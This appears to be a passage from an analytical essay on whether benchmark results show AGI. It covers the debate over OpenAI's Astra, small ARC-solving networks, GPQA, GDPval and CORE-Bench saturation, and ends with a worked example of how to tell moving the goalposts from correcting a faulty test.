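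The pool would probably contain tasks that someone can invent in an afternoon and mark in a few minutes, which many things ordinary people find easy are not. An adult can run a household for a year, remembering who dislikes mushrooms and when the boiler last broke down, but a benchmark builder is unlikely to wait a year for the score. Tying a stranger's shoelaces is also easy, but the criterion leaves unclear whether physical tasks count.

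The criterion would be a good test if its supporters decided in advance who searches, for how long and among what kinds of task. Even then, a successful search might reveal a weakness that matters little in practice. Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he doesn't find the term AGI very useful, because AI could have huge effects on society well before it can do almost everything people can.

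### The dispute over Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch on 3 September. He said that in a couple of years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

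The Charter's definition is about work, so scores on work tasks are more relevant to it than scores on games. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, which has multi-step tasks in business software, Astra scored 41.4%. These results are respectable, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

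ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that the foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI" and had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not be proof of AGI. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reported. One reason saturation isn't proof is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. A new employee, by contrast, has to work toward goals that nobody has fully stated, with colleagues who change their minds.

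In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and seemingly a genuine advance, but he mainly asked how robust its new ability was. He expected it to perform best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access, and that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

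Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated by the compact notes that Astra wrote about each game's objects and rules. The notes suggest that such models are useful, but they don't show that a neural network needs a separate symbolic component built by engineers, since Astra may have learned to write the notes without one.

Some of Astra's other scores support his doubts about robustness. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a general ability to learn, a model that scored much higher on it should also do better on most other tests. But Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same score, 61, on one version of its Intelligence Index, and that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Differences in training could explain some of these declines,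 and OpenAI's own tests show improvements in many fields. Still, a large gain on new games evidently doesn't guarantee a gain everywhere else.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Fortune, 2026), but his post didn't mention that standard. Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He accepted that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming but said it still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

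### Small networks that solve ARC-AGI-1

A small network built only for ARC puzzles gives a more direct reason for caution. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model. The company reports that the network solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, with two attempts at each. Training it from scratch and running the test took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

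The network can't read a sentence. Its whole vocabulary is ten colours and four markers, such as one for a new row. Its designers made several choices to suit the puzzles:

- They gave every cell its row and column as coordinates, so the network didn't have to discover that the puzzles are two-dimensional.
- They trained it on ARC puzzles and on recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of them. The training data included the worked examples in the public evaluation tasks, but not the test answers.
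- During the test, the system solved altered versions of each puzzle, reversed the alterations and compared the answers. Simple checks removed answers that broke a pattern found in all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the input and output grids.

Independent programmers have reported similar results. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained in an hour and a half. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* reports that a network with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public tasks with one direct answer to each. When allowed two answers per task, it solved 47.75% after training further on the test puzzles' own examples and comparing 128 candidate answers. So most of its success depended on steps taken after its original training.

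The makers reported all these scores themselves, on tasks that have been public since 2019, so they could have adjusted their methods to the puzzles. The networks also did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where Cognizant's solved about 17% and mvakde's solved 7%.

If Cognizant's figure is right, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence. People supplied much of the relevant knowledge in advance by giving the network information about rows, columns and symmetry, which counts as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. But the network also needed far less experience than a model trained on much of the internet, so it might score as more intelligent on ARC puzzles alone. It would score badly only if the formula's average included other tasks, such as reading, at which it has no skill.

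This doesn't show that a large model solves the puzzles in the same narrow way. A pocket calculator can pass an arithmetic test, but an accountant who passes it may have abilities the calculator lacks. Evidence of those abilities has to come from other tasks, and the same is true for Astra.

### Hopes attached to GPQA and GDPval

Adamczewski and his colleague Greg Burnham disagreed on Epoch AI's podcast about how much we can learn about the wider world from success on a benchmark. Their first example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than had occurred by the time models scored about 50%. He admitted that he had been naive, but he also saw a pattern in which builders design a test to capture something broad, AI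 does very well on it, and the practical benefits fall short. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

Barring outright cheating, a high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer other self-contained science questions of the same kind. Burnham thought people were wrong to expect it to show how much the model would help a working scientist.

GDPval was a more deliberate attempt to connect a test with the economy. OpenAI built it from office tasks in many occupations. The AI system receives a request and the documents it needs, and usually returns a document. As Adamczewski understood it, OpenAI had presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation. He thought it had failed at that, because productivity statistics didn't seem to reflect the scores. Burnham replied that the name, a pun on GDP, had misled people. He thought a high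 score meant that workers could hand self-contained tasks to AI, which matched his own experience with written reports. He compared these tasks to fixing bugs. By 2026, AI had transformed how software engineers worked, but it hadn't automated the profession.

Burnham's reading is safer, but it leaves open which tasks count as "the same kind". Adamczewski raised this objection himself, noting that users always want to go at least a little beyond the exact tasks in a test. If supporters of a benchmark decide which tasks are similar only after seeing where a model fails, no failure can count against the benchmark.

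They also disagreed about the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that language models could solve by 2019. Adamczewski thought that AI would have had little impact if it had stopped improving at that level. Burnham saw the result as a sign that computers were learning to use language flexibly. He thought that even models at GPT-4's level would have had large economic effects as people found uses for them. The question is hard to settle because a useful technology may take years to be adopted widely enough to affect productivity figures.

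### What remained to be measured on CORE-Bench

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how far a high score on CORE-Bench Hard generalizes. The benchmark has 45 tasks. In each, an AI agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must run the code and answer questions about the results.

In late 2025 these tasks still looked difficult. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 26.7% in a harness called CORE-Agent. Once stronger agents came close to the maximum score, Nadgir and colleagues studied records of the agents' actions. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a file that already contained the answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these faults.

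The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39. The best agent solved all 39, and several others missed only one. GPT-5 scored 84.6% in OpenAI's Codex harness, up from 26.7% earlier, but both the tasks and the harness had changed. The harness alone can change a score a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent on the same tasks.

Removing the shortcuts therefore didn't lower the best scores, which suggests that the agents could reproduce results without them. Nadgir and colleagues then tried 12 agents on 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the main benchmark had hardly covered. The agents scored between 84% and 100%. Each task is worth about five percentage points, so the individual scores are imprecise, but the skill clearly carried over to neighbouring fields.

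Other measurements showed weaknesses that accuracy scores did not. Five agents succeeded on 93% of repeated attempts, but their average stated confidence was only 32%. That confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a scientist couldn't use it to decide which results to check. GPT-5.3-Codex was as accurate as GPT-5.4 at high effort but cost about 60% less.

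Finally, the researchers ran an experiment outside the benchmark. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in 50 sessions, half with GPT-5.4 and half without AI. The sessions without AI lasted about 2.1 times as long. Five of these 25 sessions reached the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. After the initial setup, GPT-5.4 worked without human help in 19 of its 25 sessions.

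This is more useful evidence about scientific work than another point of accuracy would be, but the participants also co-wrote the study. They had no independently verified answers, so they measured how quickly people finished and not whether the results were right.

### Moving the goalposts or correcting the measure?

People who believe that AI has reached general intelligence often accuse sceptics of rejecting every test as soon as a machine passes it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about Marcus. Marcus helped write a definition of AGI as the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", but in September he judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and thought it might have completed one or two of them.

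The bet dates from December 2024, ten months before the definition came out, so Marcus did not invent those tasks in response to Astra. But Forrester is right that several of the tasks are too hard to test general intelligence. Hardly any well-educated adults could write a Pulitzer-winning book or make a Nobel-worthy discovery. The bet is a reasonable forecast about AI, but a system could fail most of the tasks and still meet the definition.

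Older claims about AGI also give the accusation some force. Burnham recalled a list of conditions for AGI that included a high score on Winograd schemas. If critics drop each condition once a machine meets it, no result can change their minds.

However, researchers often learn that a test was faulty only when something passes it, and replacing the test is then reasonable. The builders of the Winograd challenge concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine needs common sense to solve it, and the small ARC networks give a similar reason to think that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows less about intelligence than expected. A fair way to judge a replacement is to ask whether the stated fault would have disqualified the old test before a machine passed it. The shortcuts in CORE-Bench would have disqualified it, but a machine's success is not in itself a fault in the test.

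Writing down predictions beforehand makes this easier to check. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has general ability. She expects a system with that ability to pass a test 95% of the time, and one without it to pass 10% of the time. If the system passes, her estimate should rise to about 70%, since 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, and 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 0.70.

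Now suppose a narrow program passes the same test first, and she raises the 10% to 60%. The narrow program's success is a legitimate reason for that change, and the new system's success should then raise her estimate only from 20% to 28%. If she had written down 10% and changed it only after the new system passed, she would be moving the goalposts. Without a written figure, nobody else can tell which she did, and she may not remember.

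ARC Prize stated its caveat about saturation before Astra took the test, so it can't have invented the caveat to explain away the score. Marcus also predicted trouble with open-ended tasks, but he gave no numbers or deadline, and almost any model will have some trouble with them. Adamczewski's surprise about GPQA would be more informative if he had written down in 2020 how large an economic effect he expected.

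Burnham suggested an experiment that could test this kind of prediction. Evaluators could keep two unrelated benchmarks hidden, perhaps one of dull office work and one of video games, and see whether scores on both rise together, which would be a sign of general ability. He acknowledged that an AI company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the hidden benchmarks.
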